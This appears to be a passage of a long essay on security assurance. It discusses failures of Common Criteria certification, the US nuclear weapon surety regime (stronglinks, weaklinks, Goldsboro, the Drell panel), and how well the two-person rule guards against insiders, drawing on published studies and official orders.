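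The public can rarely find out why a certificate ended. In their first study, Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, and only two of those products had a recorded flaw. They also read 25 maintenance updates, the short reports that extend a certificate to a slightly changed product. Several dismissed a known flaw as outside the target of evaluation and put the reasons in a confidential document. In another case, the developer kept a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that users would leave it switched off.

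### Timing leaks in certified chips

Two groups of flaws published in 2019, TPM-Fail and Minerva, affected chips and cards with EAL4+ certificates. In both, the time a device took to create a digital signature depended slightly on secret numbers, and an attacker who timed enough signatures could calculate the private key. TPM-Fail affected a chip from STMicroelectronics that protects keys inside computers.

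Minerva affected the Athena IDProtect smart card, which used a certified cryptographic library from Atmel. The library's security target described a secure set of functions and a fast set without protection against this kind of leak. The card probably used the fast set by mistake. Atmel's documents were accurate, so an evaluator looking only at the library would have had no reason to fail it. The mistake was in how the card's developers combined certified parts, and the evaluation of the finished card should have caught it.

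Both groups of researchers used public certification documents to identify other products that might be affected, so those documents have been useful even when the certificate was misleading.

### Where evaluations go wrong

Patel (2026), in *SoK*, examines the evaluation process itself, which studies of known flaws do not, and sorts its failures into nine classes. The classification draws on public documents and on Patel's experience testing network and server products at one accredited US laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

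| Class | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The boundary is too wide to document, or leaves out what customers rely on | Include only components whose evidence someone has agreed to supply |
| Profile conformance | The product lacks something the protection profile demands | Compare the actual build with the profile before signing up |
| Requirement coverage | The product behaves differently from its security target | Run the laboratory's published tests first |
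| Evidence | Documents do not describe the build, or tests leave no proof | Write from the build and plan how to record each result |
| Cryptography | The vendor cannot vouch for bought-in algorithms or random numbers | List all the cryptography and start on the random numbers early |
| Functional testing | Laboratories test the easy functions more fully than the hard ones | Build in ways to trigger failures during tests |
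| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for an all-out attack | List third-party components and buy deeper testing separately |
| User guidance | The instructions do not lead to the evaluated configuration | Have a newcomer follow them on a new device |
| Change after certification | Updates and new settings take the product away from what the laboratory tested | Add a command that shows whether the device is still in its certified state |

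Many of these failures waste time without letting a bad product through. If a security target lists twelve encryption options and the evaluator finds only nine in the product, the vendor has to correct the document or the product, and the evaluation has worked. Failures are more dangerous when everything appears to pass. For example, an evaluator who types a wrong password over an encrypted connection can record that the device closed the connection, but not whether it rejected the password or crashed. Laboratories also tend to test one requirement at a time, so they can miss flaws that appear only when two features interact.

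Patel thinks vendors could prevent seven of the nine classes on their own. The other two, vulnerability analysis and change after certification, result from how the Common Criteria work. A laboratory has limited time to search for unknown flaws, and a certificate covers only one version. When the vendor releases a security patch, the owner has to choose between certified software with a known flaw and patched software that nobody has certified.

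The remedies are cheap and mostly sensible, but nobody has tested whether they reduce flaws. Patel does not say how common each class is, and cannot describe client cases because of confidentiality. The account is most reliable on cryptographic testing, where Patel did most of the work, and least reliable on vulnerability analysis, which matters most for resisting attackers.

### Who pays the laboratory

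Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria offered a more basic explanation in 2009. The vendor knows far more about the product than the buyer, and it chooses and pays the laboratory. A strict laboratory delays its client's sales and may lose the next contract to a more lenient one. Patel summarises their argument that certification can become security theatre, which reassures buyers without protecting them. Steven Murdoch, Mike Bond and Anderson took the argument further in 2012, using as their standard example a terminal in which shoppers type their card's PIN. An attacker could defeat it by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. The people who relied on the terminal were not allowed to see the evaluation report.

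Britain's national certification body had never certified this terminal, although Patel calls it certified. It had only been through a Common Criteria evaluation, so the case is better evidence against unsupervised laboratories than against the full certification process.

Vendors can also make certification easier by claiming little, even when the laboratory is honest. Janovsky and colleagues describe a network camera whose certification report states that attackers have "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network connection, which is how most attackers would reach a camera. Patel adds that vendors often hire consultants to write the security target, and that some of them look for the smallest claim they can get certified.

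Defenders of the system can point to several checks. Laboratories must meet ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for competence, and the national bodies that supervise them must meet ISO/IEC 17065. The national body reviews every evaluation and does not depend on one vendor's business. Shared protection profiles stop vendors from leaving awkward parts of a product out of the evaluation, at least for the types of product they cover. Accreditation is probably the weakest of these checks, because a competent laboratory still wants to keep its clients. Profiles are a better safeguard against narrow claims, although the American ones assume only a weak attacker.

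Smart cards are the strongest evidence in favour of certification. Their evaluators specialise, compare methods and examine each layer of a card separately, and Janovsky and colleagues argue in their second study that this makes the cards more secure. Successful attacks on them usually take experts a long time. But ROCA and EUCLEAK were flaws in Infineon products from this same part of the industry, where accredited laboratories did the evaluations and one of the most experienced national bodies oversaw them. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone was lenient with Infineon to keep its business. The evaluators seem to have missed a mathematical weakness that nobody had told them to look for, and a laboratory paid by the buyer could easily have missed it too.

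Better data could show how much the payments matter. If vendors reward lenient laboratories, products from some laboratories should have more flaws than similar products from others. Certification reports name the laboratory, and the sec-certs program already extracts the names, but neither study compares the laboratories this way.

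## How are nuclear weapons assured against accident and deliberate misuse?

Researchers found flaws in certified smart cards by buying and attacking them. Nobody can do that with a nuclear weapon, and its owners must find any flaws before a first failure. They also cannot make it safe just by making it hard to set off. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook, sets out the requirement that insiders call "always/never". A weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never at any other time or for any other reason.

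The two halves of the rule conflict, because a switch that keeps a warhead safe until launch is one more part that can fail when the warhead should work. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs most of the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, wanted to add such a switch to missile warheads, and the Army objected for this reason. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* reports that safety improvements the engineers thought urgent routinely took years, even decades, to get military approval and money from Congress.

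### Safety, security and use control

Stevens (2001), looking back on three decades as a Sandia engineer in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, defines each part of surety as a probability. Safety concerns the chance of a nuclear detonation from spontaneous or accidental causes, such as a fire on a bomber. Physical security concerns the chance of losing possession of a weapon to someone dangerous, such as raiders at a storage site. Use control concerns the chance that an adversary could produce a nuclear detonation once physical security has failed, for example if the raiders escape with a bomb.

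The first nuclear weapons were easy to keep safe in peacetime because crews kept the fissile core, the uranium or plutonium that produces the nuclear explosion, apart from the rest of the bomb until a mission. Stevens calls this control "absolute, not probabilistic" for everything except deliberate human acts, and even a military saboteur would first have had to get the core from its civilian custodian. From the mid-1950s, factories sealed the fissile material inside the bomb's conventional explosive. These "sealed-pit" weapons used scarce material more efficiently and could be readied faster, but a bomb in storage now contained everything needed for a nuclear explosion. The United States was also starting to station weapons in other NATO countries, which made unauthorised use a serious worry.

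### Why accidents got a number and attackers did not

The early sealed-pit weapons had to meet limits of between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000, according to a review that Stevens cites, and the limit later tightened to one in a million per exposure. One Defense Department study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. People disagreed for years about what such figures meant. By the late 1960s, Weaver writes, it was unclear whether a stated probability applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, or to a year or a lifetime. Some agencies also factored in the small chance of an accident happening at all, which made their weapons look safer.

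In 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set criteria that limit the probability of a premature nuclear detonation caused by component malfunctions, "in the absence of any input except for specified signals".

| Situation | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|
| "Prior to receipt of the pre-arm signal", in normal storage and operation | One in a billion per weapon lifetime |
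| Before the same signal, in abnormal environments such as a crash or fire | One in a million per exposure or accident |
| The conventional explosive starts to detonate at a single point, as it probably would in a crash | One in a million that a nuclear detonation follows |

A nuclear detonation here means a nuclear energy release greater than that of four pounds of TNT. The second limit applies once an accident has happened, so a designer cannot meet it by relying on Air Force pilots to avoid accidents.

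The phrase about inputs matters for deliberate misuse because an attacker supplies inputs. A weapon could meet all three limits and still be easy for a knowledgeable thief to detonate. Stevens explains that the risk of unauthorised use depends on the threat, and that engineers address it with threat scenarios that "cannot meaningfully be defined probabilistically". He defines use control as a probability only "conceptually" and gives no figure for it.

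The current rules also treat accidents and deliberate misuse differently. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) retains the one-in-a-billion and one-in-a-million limits for accidents. For use control, it requires features that allow timely authorised use while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorised detonation. Its numerical requirements for those features are delay times, listed in a classified attachment. A delay time is closer to the elapsed-time score in a Common Criteria evaluation than to a failure rate.

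### Reaching one in a million

Sandia set up a safety department at about the time of Walske's letter, and its engineers concluded that existing methods could not produce a figure trustworthy enough to show that a weapon met the limit of one in a million. Too few weapons had been in accidents, and the possible accidents were too varied to list.

The department tested how parts behave when they burn or break. Earlier designers had assumed, for example, that soldered joints would come apart in a fire, or that a short circuit to ground would leave the weapon a dud. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) explains that these assumptions had no technical basis and that some short circuits led to further, more dangerous faults. The tests showed that circuit boards could melt and connect to the wrong places, and that an impact could force a switch closed. The department put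 the charred hardware in a "burned board room" and took Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials to see it.

Within two years the engineers had a new approach, enhanced nuclear detonation safety. It relied on three principles meant to keep a weapon safe in any accident, including one nobody had foreseen.

Isolation means keeping energy that could set off the weapon away from the parts needed for a nuclear detonation. A barrier around those parts blocks lightning and stray current. But the weapon also has to work, so the barrier needs a strong switch, called a stronglink, that can let energy through.

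Incompatibility means that the gateway responds only to something an accident is very unlikely to produce. Older safety switches often ran on ordinary direct current, which the loose wires in a wrecked bomber could easily supply. A stronglink needs a particular complex pattern of pulses and locks in the safe position if it receives a different one. Modern weapons typically have two stronglinks. One needs a pattern that a person must enter, because the weapon does not store it, and the other needs a pattern showing that the weapon is on its intended flight path.

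Inoperability deals with accidents severe enough to destroy the barrier. Designers include a weaklink, a part that is essential for detonation and is designed to fail early. In a fire, for example, the weaklink might melt well before the barrier and the stronglinks give way, so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time stray current could reach its vital parts. Engineers can use well-understood properties such as melting points to make sure the parts fail in the right order, without having to predict how hot the fire will get.

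Donnell argues that testing cannot make a finished weapon safe. Realistic destructive tests cost too much, some need facilities that don't exist, and no number of them would cover every possible accident. Designers should therefore assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may all occur in one accident, in the worst possible order, which is close to assuming that an enemy planned the accident.

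Sandia's engineers add a fourth principle, independence, to reach the required figure with parts that can be tested. It is hard to demonstrate that a single device fails only once in a million accidents, but one failure in a thousand is a more realistic target. If two safety subsystems each meet that target and fail independently, both will fail in only one accident in a million. With a third independent subsystem, all three will fail in only one in a billion.

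Common-cause failures make this multiplication understate the risk. If one accident in 100,000 defeats both subsystems at once, the chance that both fail is about 11 in a million, or 11 times the limit. Weaver admits that independence gets harder to achieve as a design becomes more complex. The one-in-a-million figure is therefore only as reliable as the engineers' argument that they have found the shared weaknesses.

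### Stopping someone who means harm

Engineers check that lightning and other natural sources will not reproduce a stronglink's pattern. This is a sensible test against accidents, but a person might know the pattern, so use control needs separate measures.

The best-known control against unauthorized use is the permissive action link, a device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone enters the right code. Missile and bomber crews also need a code from outside before they can use their weapons. Some weapons let their keepers disable them without an explosion, and some automatically damage their own critical parts if they detect tampering. According to the Department of Defense, not every weapon has every feature. Public descriptions give little more detail than this, so outsiders know that the controls exist but not how long they would delay a skilled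 attacker.

In the 1950s, warheads were protected from sabotage mainly by guards. In January 1958 an Air Force study group examined the warhead for the first US long-range missiles, on which Stevens was the project engineer. The group added a standard paragraph warning that the warhead, "like all other warheads investigated, can be sabotaged" by someone who knew its circuits and had some equipment and a little time. Stevens's supervisor, Robert Peurifoy, did not want to rely on physical security alone, and had him add switches that would close only when they sensed the motion of flight. The Army opposed this change, but it went ahead because the Air Force study group supported it. The switches were meant to catch honest mistakes by friendly troops, and Stevens does not claim that they would have stopped the kind of saboteur the study group described.

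Security still depends heavily on guards. The armed services test them in force-on-force exercises, in which one side plays the attackers, and combine the results with engineering studies of the site. If attackers reach a weapon anyway, the guards have orders to regain control of it immediately. Use control has to delay unauthorized use long enough for them to do so.

### Who checks the designers

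Stevens's account of the mid-1950s is a good argument for outside review. Two Sandia project leaders, Don Cotter and Lee Hollingsworth, disagreed about whether a bomb needed one arming switch or two. They led the laboratory's safety discussions but were also responsible for finishing their own weapons, and nobody independent was there to decide between them. Both designs went into the stockpile. Around the same time, a Sandia vice-president made clear that he would accept some loss of safety to keep a project on schedule.

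Donald Quarles, a former president of Sandia who had become Secretary of the Air Force, raised the alarm in 1957. A board of military officers reviewed 14 sealed-pit projects in about six weeks and made 18 recommendations. Some people at Sandia complained of "incredible what-iffing", but the laboratory spent the next year working out changes.

The Air Force then set up permanent study groups, which produced 13 reports in their first year. The groups examined the whole weapon system, including the aircraft, the procedures and the crew. Their members were officers from the commands that would fly, supply and store the weapons, plus a voting member from Sandia. One of the officers, John Rawlings, realised that hardware alone could not provide enough safety, and his thinking led to the two-person rule and to screening people for reliability.

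Each armed service that has nuclear weapons still runs such groups, under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014). The Energy Department's weapons agency also takes part. If the two departments cannot settle a disagreement, they can take it to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of senior officials, under a Department of Energy (2009) procedure.

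Stevens traces the right to record a minority opinion back to 1960. The Department of Defense (1996) required a service to enclose the study group's own report with its official assessment, so senior readers could see where the service had departed from the group's views. Under the same rules, technical advisers could speak in support of the member they worked for but could not file findings or minority opinions of their own, so an adviser who spotted a problem needed a member willing to raise it.

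Other reviewers act as the enemy. Stevens lists Sandia specialists in adversary simulation and use control from 1961 to 1981. In the early 1980s, the Army's Pershing II missile raised concern about deliberate unauthorised launch, in which people fire a missile without a valid order. Studies of the Army's nuclear systems followed in 1984 and 1985. The results of this work are themselves dangerous. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars people from two-person teams that could reach a weapon if they have access to secret information on how to get past a weapon's protections.

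Before a unit can work with nuclear weapons, its service has to certify the people, procedures, equipment, software and buildings involved. Inspectors normally return at least every two years. Each July the services report which of their study groups' findings are unresolved, so known problems should at least stay visible.

By 1976, Sandia was contributing to an annual safety report to the President. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) required a joint annual report to the President. Its 2024 replacement instead calls for annual reports to the President or Congress "as directed".

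Stevens thinks good reviewers need management's support, some independence and, most importantly, a deep knowledge of the technology. Formally independent laboratories missed the ROCA vulnerability, which supports his view.

### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to the official summary that Donnell reprints, one bomb came down by parachute with little damage, the other broke apart when it hit the ground, and there was no explosion.

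Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, gave a much less comforting account in a secret 1969 memo. The bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of them. Only a low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". Jones doubted the switch's reliability because crews had flown with the same kind in the wrong position after a short circuit or a mistake. The bombs were Mark 39s, the type on which Hollingsworth had settled for one arming switch.

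The Goldsboro accident changed how engineers thought about safety devices. Several of the devices worked by sensing that the bomb was falling, but a bomb falls in much the same way whether the crew releases it or the aircraft breaks up. Donnell credits the accident with the idea that a weapon needs an unmistakable sign of human intent, which became the stronglink's signal.

But the change was slow. Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, said the story "scared the hell out of him", and in May 1961 President Kennedy issued a memorandum on responsibility for nuclear weapon safety. Work on the new signals did not start until the late 1960s. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons kept flying around the clock until January 1968, when one crashed near Thule in Greenland and the government ended the flights the next day.

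### The Drell panel, 1990

By the early 1970s Sandia knew how to build a safer weapon, but it had little power to get one into service. In 1974 it formally questioned the safety of bombs and missiles on aircraft at high alert. Nearly every weapon in the stockpile needed changes to fully meet the new approach, and neither the Defense Department nor the laboratories wanted to pay for a general refit. They mostly waited for new weapons to replace old ones.

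The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to review the safety of the weapons in service. In December 1990 they reported that only about half of the stockpile had enhanced nuclear detonation safety, more than twenty years after Sandia began developing it. The panel wanted every weapon to have it. For weapons carried by aircraft, it also recommended conventional explosive that is very hard to set off by accident and a casing that would keep molten plutonium from escaping in a fire.

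The panel turned an old technical problem into a political one, which the internal reviewers had failed to do. Its direct effect is harder to judge. The defence secretary had already removed one type of missile from alert bombers over safety concerns in June 1990, before the report came out. In 1991 the two departments issued a joint policy on surety, Sandia created a directorate for it, and President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert. But the Cold War was ending, and many of the older weapons would have been retired anyway.

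One recommendation, to use a safer explosive, raised the always/never conflict again. The safer explosive is heavier and bulkier, so a missile that carries it loses range or carries fewer warheads. Some US warheads still don't use it, although the Defense Department states that all of them meet the numerical limits.

### The rules in 2026

The Defense Department has four surety standards, which cover accidents involving nuclear weapons, deliberate arming or launch without authority, inadvertent arming or launch, and unauthorised access. The official in charge said in the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not changed substantively since 1960. The fourth used to require "adequate security". The 2024 version aims to prevent unauthorised access or action "by physical or digital means", because modern weapon systems depend much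 more on software. The services do not have to apply the new wording until the department has rewritten its detailed rules.

The Energy Department, which builds, repairs and dismantles the weapons, revised its own order in August 2026. Its plants need two independent measures against every credible sequence of events that could lead to an accidental detonation, and each measure must be able to stop the sequence alone. The plants should eliminate a hazard if they can, and prefer engineered protection to written procedures. If the second measure is missing, only the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security can approve the work. Both departments acknowledge that "prevent" does not mean prevention is certain.

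One requirement on deliberate misuse is now worded more loosely. Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2009), new and refurbished weapons "must" have design features to prevent deliberate unauthorised use. The 2026 order replaces "must" with "should", but it still requires designers to meet the whole standard and refers them to the classified attachment. Outsiders cannot tell whether the requirement is weaker in practice.

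The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a companion order approved on the same day, also covers acts meant to stop a weapon from working when the President wants it to. Secretly putting a faulty chip in a warhead, for example, threatens the "always" half of the rule.

### Does the clean record vindicate the regime?

Donnell counts 32 serious accidents with US nuclear weapons, none of which produced even a partial nuclear detonation. In one severe case, a bomber collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, and the conventional explosive in two of its hydrogen bombs went off on impact. The explosions scattered radioactive material but, as the designers had intended, did not cause a nuclear detonation, and luck alone is a poor explanation for that.

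However, the record is much too short to confirm the official limit. If each of the 32 accidents had carried a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a nuclear detonation, which is 10,000 times the limit, there would still have been about a 72% chance that none of them did. The rule of three from surgery implies only that the risk per accident was below about 9%, assuming all the accidents were alike.

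The accidents differed in ways that weaken the case further. In many of the early ones the fissile core was not in the weapon, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. Most of the others involved sealed-pit weapons with the older switches, which Sandia's own tests later discredited. The good record therefore comes largely from designs that the engineers no longer trusted. Weaver quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's remark about the space shuttle *Challenger* that in Russian roulette, "the first shot got off safely" is little comfort for the next.

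The safety argument for modern designs is stronger, but fewer accidents have tested them. The last accident on Weaver's list was in 1980, when a technician in Arkansas dropped a socket that punctured a missile's fuel tank, and the missile exploded in its silo some hours later. Accidents became rarer partly because bombers stopped flying with nuclear weapons, so the decline is better evidence for that decision than for stronglinks. Smaller incidents have continued. In 2008 a maintenance crew in Wyoming discovered that there had been an unnoticed fire in a missile silo five days earlier.

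The strongest point in the regime's favour is that it found serious faults before any of them caused a nuclear explosion. Without waiting for better statistics, Sandia's engineers burned circuit boards, saw that their assumptions were wrong and redesigned the weapons. The strongest point against it is that the old weapons then stayed in service for so long. The delay did no harm in the end, but nobody could have known that at the time.

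Specialists now seem fairly relaxed about accidents. Most participants at a 2012 workshop in Washington were not greatly worried about the safety of existing warheads, and were more concerned about command and control, cyberattacks and use control. The public record is least informative on those subjects. No one has ever set off a US nuclear weapon without authority, but the government publishes a list of accidents and no comparable list of attempts at misuse, so nobody outside the government can say how often anyone has tried to defeat the locks.

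## How well does the two-person rule guard against insiders?

Fences and guards do little to stop someone who is allowed inside, so the United States relies on two people watching each other when they have access to its nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense calls this two-person rule the most important part of procedural security. The rule works only if each person can recognise a wrong act by the other and is willing to stop it, which is why much of the official wording concerns who may serve in the pair.

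### Who counts as the second person

Under the Department of Defense's *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996), at least two authorised people had to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allowed an exception. Both had to understand the safety and security requirements and be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task, so a guard who could not follow what a technician was doing would not have qualified as the second person.

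The two-person rule is meant to ensure that no one acting alone can perform "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon, its delivery system or certain critical components, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013). Each member of an Air Force team must have passed reliability screening, completed surety training and been assigned to the task. Members must also know the task's surety requirements and be able to detect a wrong step promptly.

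A no-lone zone is an area where nobody may be alone. The Air Force counts a violation whenever someone alone in one has the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, even if the person touches nothing. Reports of violations could therefore show how often the rule lapses without waiting for an attack, but outsiders rarely see them. Airmen may break the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, but a war exercise does not count as one.

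The Department of Energy has its own two-person rule for the plants that assemble and dismantle weapons. Its *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026) requires a two-person team in the area whenever a weapon is not secured by a dual-lock system or another security system that safety reviewers have evaluated. Each member must be positioned to detect a wrong act and respond to it.

The requirements are stricter when a weapon is especially vulnerable, for example when its conventional explosive is exposed. In that case, nobody may be alone within about six feet of it. Both team members watch every operation, and each is responsible for its safety. Someone reads each step aloud, the workers carry it out, and someone records that it is done. If the two workers cannot step back from the weapon during the reading, a third person must read the steps.

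The plant can return to the ordinary level of the two-person rule once the weapon will detonate only after receiving coded signals or sensing the conditions of flight. It can also do so when a cover or container keeps a lone person from reaching the weapon quickly. The strictest form of the rule therefore applies when the hardware gives the least protection. The two-person rule is mostly a procedure, and elsewhere the Department of Energy prefers engineered protection to procedures.

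In missile launch centres, the hardware enforces the rule. According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, a launch requires two keys, placed too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed. A tired or lenient officer cannot waive the requirement. But turning the keys shows only that two people took part, not that either checked the order.

### Screening people and separating secrets

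Everyone on a two-person team must first pass a reliability programme. Officials investigate the candidate's background, grant a security clearance, and check the person's medical fitness, personnel file and qualifications. They also interview the candidate, who can disclose anything that might affect the decision. Certified members undergo periodic evaluation and lose their nuclear duties if they no longer meet the standard.

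Screening makes it less likely that either team member is dangerous, and the two-person rule limits what a dangerous member can do alone. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, the nuclear security scholars Bunn and Sagan warn against relying much on screening. Their cases come from banks, armies and intelligence agencies as well as nuclear sites. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee there for many years.

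Colleagues may also notice a problem and do nothing. In one study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, 97% had worried supervisors or co-workers before the attack. The study covers only people who went on to attack, so a manager cannot use that figure to estimate how many employees who worry their colleagues are harmless.

A separate rule keeps people with the most dangerous knowledge away from the weapons. The US government sorts secret data about nuclear weapons into numbered categories called Sigmas. The Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) defines Sigma 14 as data on how vulnerable US weapons are to deliberate unauthorised use that could lead to a nuclear detonation, and to acts that would prevent authorised use. Sigma 15 covers how use-control systems are designed and how they work. The Department of Defense's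 definition of Sigma 14 leaves out the prevention of authorised use but explicitly includes "bypass scenarios".

In April 2013, the Department of Defense introduced its rule barring people with Sigma 14 access from two-person teams, with six months' notice. It probably did so because someone who knows a weapon's weaknesses could do something harmful that a partner would not recognise as wrong. But the rule also excludes the people best able to recognise such an act. It does not cover people with Sigma 15 access, and the Energy Department does not list a similar rule among its requirements for team members.

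The case of Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence analyst convicted of espionage in 2001, supports this kind of separation. Bunn and Sagan describe how he searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. They recommend especially close monitoring of people who know how an organisation protects itself.

### When two people fail together

The arithmetic for a weapon's two safety subsystems also applies to a two-person team. If, for example, each member missed one dangerous mistake in 1,000 and their lapses were independent, both would miss one in a million.

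Now suppose that a tenth of each person's failures have a cause that affects both, such as an error in the written procedure or a very long shift. These shared failures alone happen once in 10,000 occasions. The remaining failures coincide only by chance:

(0.1 × 0.001) + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001

The pair now fails about 100 times as often as it would if all lapses were independent, and shared causes account for more than 99% of its failures. Adding a third equally careful person would hardly help if the shared causes affected all three. Halving the fraction of lapses that come from shared causes would almost halve the pair's failure rate.

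Nobody outside the government can replace these figures with measured ones. NTI's *A Perfect Record* warns that the risk assessments behind US nuclear weapon systems may not adequately account for human error and judgement.

The arithmetic so far covers honest mistakes. If one member of the team means harm, only the other can stop them, and on the same figures that person will miss the act once in 1,000 occasions rather than once in a million. The real chance is probably higher, since an insider can wait for a partner who is tired, inexperienced or too trusting. If the partner is working with the insider, the rule offers no protection.

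### Three nuclear lapses and a bank robbery

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with twelve cruise missiles that were due for retirement. They believed all the missiles had dummy warheads, but six had nuclear ones. The bomber flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed.

The missiles left storage because verification failed, not because someone was alone with them, and no malicious insider was involved. Several crews in turn should have checked the missiles, but they seem to have relied on one another. The bomber's navigator inspected only one of the two racks, which happened to be the one without nuclear warheads. After that, nobody knew that the warheads were on the aircraft, so nobody applied the two-person rule or the other nuclear protections while it stood on the two airfields.

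In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four layers of fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. They reached the wall of a building that holds enough weapons-grade uranium for thousands of weapons. Bunn and Sagan report that the protesters set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been giving ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard hammering before dawn and assumed it was construction work.

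The Y-12 break-in did not test the two-person rule, because the protesters were outsiders and never reached the uranium. Detection and response failed there, and the case does show how a shared cause can disable many guards at once, since the same faulty equipment had led them all to dismiss alarms.

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to a monthly proficiency test. It suspended 34 officers at first, and the number implicated later passed 90. Investigators found the cheating during a drug inquiry.

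Officers at Malmstrom cheated on their tests, and the reliability programme, which depends on people reporting their colleagues, failed too. Nobody alleged that an officer had been alone with the launch controls, so the two-person rule was not broken. But the rule relies on each officer knowing the job and being willing to report a partner's misconduct. The cheating cast more doubt on the officers' willingness to report than on their knowledge, since many could probably have passed honestly and cheated because commanders used near-perfect scores to decide promotions.

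Bunn and Sagan's clearest example of a defeated two-person control is the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. Thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced the managers to help steal £26 million. Both managers may have been honest, so better screening would not have prevented the robbery. The two-person control protected the bank against one corrupt manager, but not against a common cause, the threat to the families, that compromised both managers.

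People also conspire willingly. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to a group of insiders.

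The 10% is a share of recorded crimes, so it doesn't measure how likely any two colleagues are to conspire. Its match with the tenth in the calculation is a coincidence. Bunn and Sagan's cases are good evidence that two-person controls can fail in these ways, but they can't show how often such controls succeed, because Bunn and Sagan chose them to illustrate mistakes. They recommend designing nuclear security to withstand even a small group of insiders wherever possible, which requires safeguards beyond a second person.

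### Can more guards mean less security?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire. One of the new guards might be working with the attackers and could defeat the whole force alone. Guards who know that others are also on watch may be less vigilant, which he called social shirking. People who feel better protected may also take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

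In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards affect one another but questioned how strongly. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn found it more plausible that each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, and he also tried 0.95. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops an attack, assuming the guards' chances of success are otherwise independent.

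| Guards | No shirking | Sagan: minus 15 points | Bunn: times 0.85 | Bunn: times 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | Over 99% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | Over 99% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version of the model, a force of six guards is useless. Bunn thought this unlikely because many sites around the world employ far more guards than that, presumably for a reason. Adding a second guard helps in every column of the table, though under Sagan's assumptions shirking removes about half of the benefit. The model is therefore a better argument against a third or fourth guard than against the two-person rule. It assumes that all the guards are loyal.

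Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple guard force with all three of Sagan's effects. Common-cause failures could make a larger force less secure, and shirking wasted effort and made the common-cause problem worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. These results are consistent with the arithmetic for two-person teams, but a simulation built on Sagan's hypotheses cannot show how strong the effects are at a real site.

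Bunn added that a larger guard force can deal better with a traitor. If one of five guards sides with three attackers, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one of twenty should make little difference. A very small force may not have enough people to apply a two-person rule to its own critical duties. He noted that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

Two-person teams also carry the risk that an extra person will turn out to be the insider, since each additional worker has access. The Defense Department's 1996 rules dealt with this risk by requiring units to use as few people as an operation allowed, but normally at least two.

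### What the second person adds

Day to day, the two-person rule is probably most useful for catching honest mistakes. A technician who accidentally skips a step has no reason to hide it, and a partner who has just heard the step read aloud is well placed to notice. Catching mistakes may matter more than stopping traitors. Bunn and Sagan quote a US security expert who considers careless or complacent insiders a greater threat than malicious ones, partly because they often help outsiders without meaning to.

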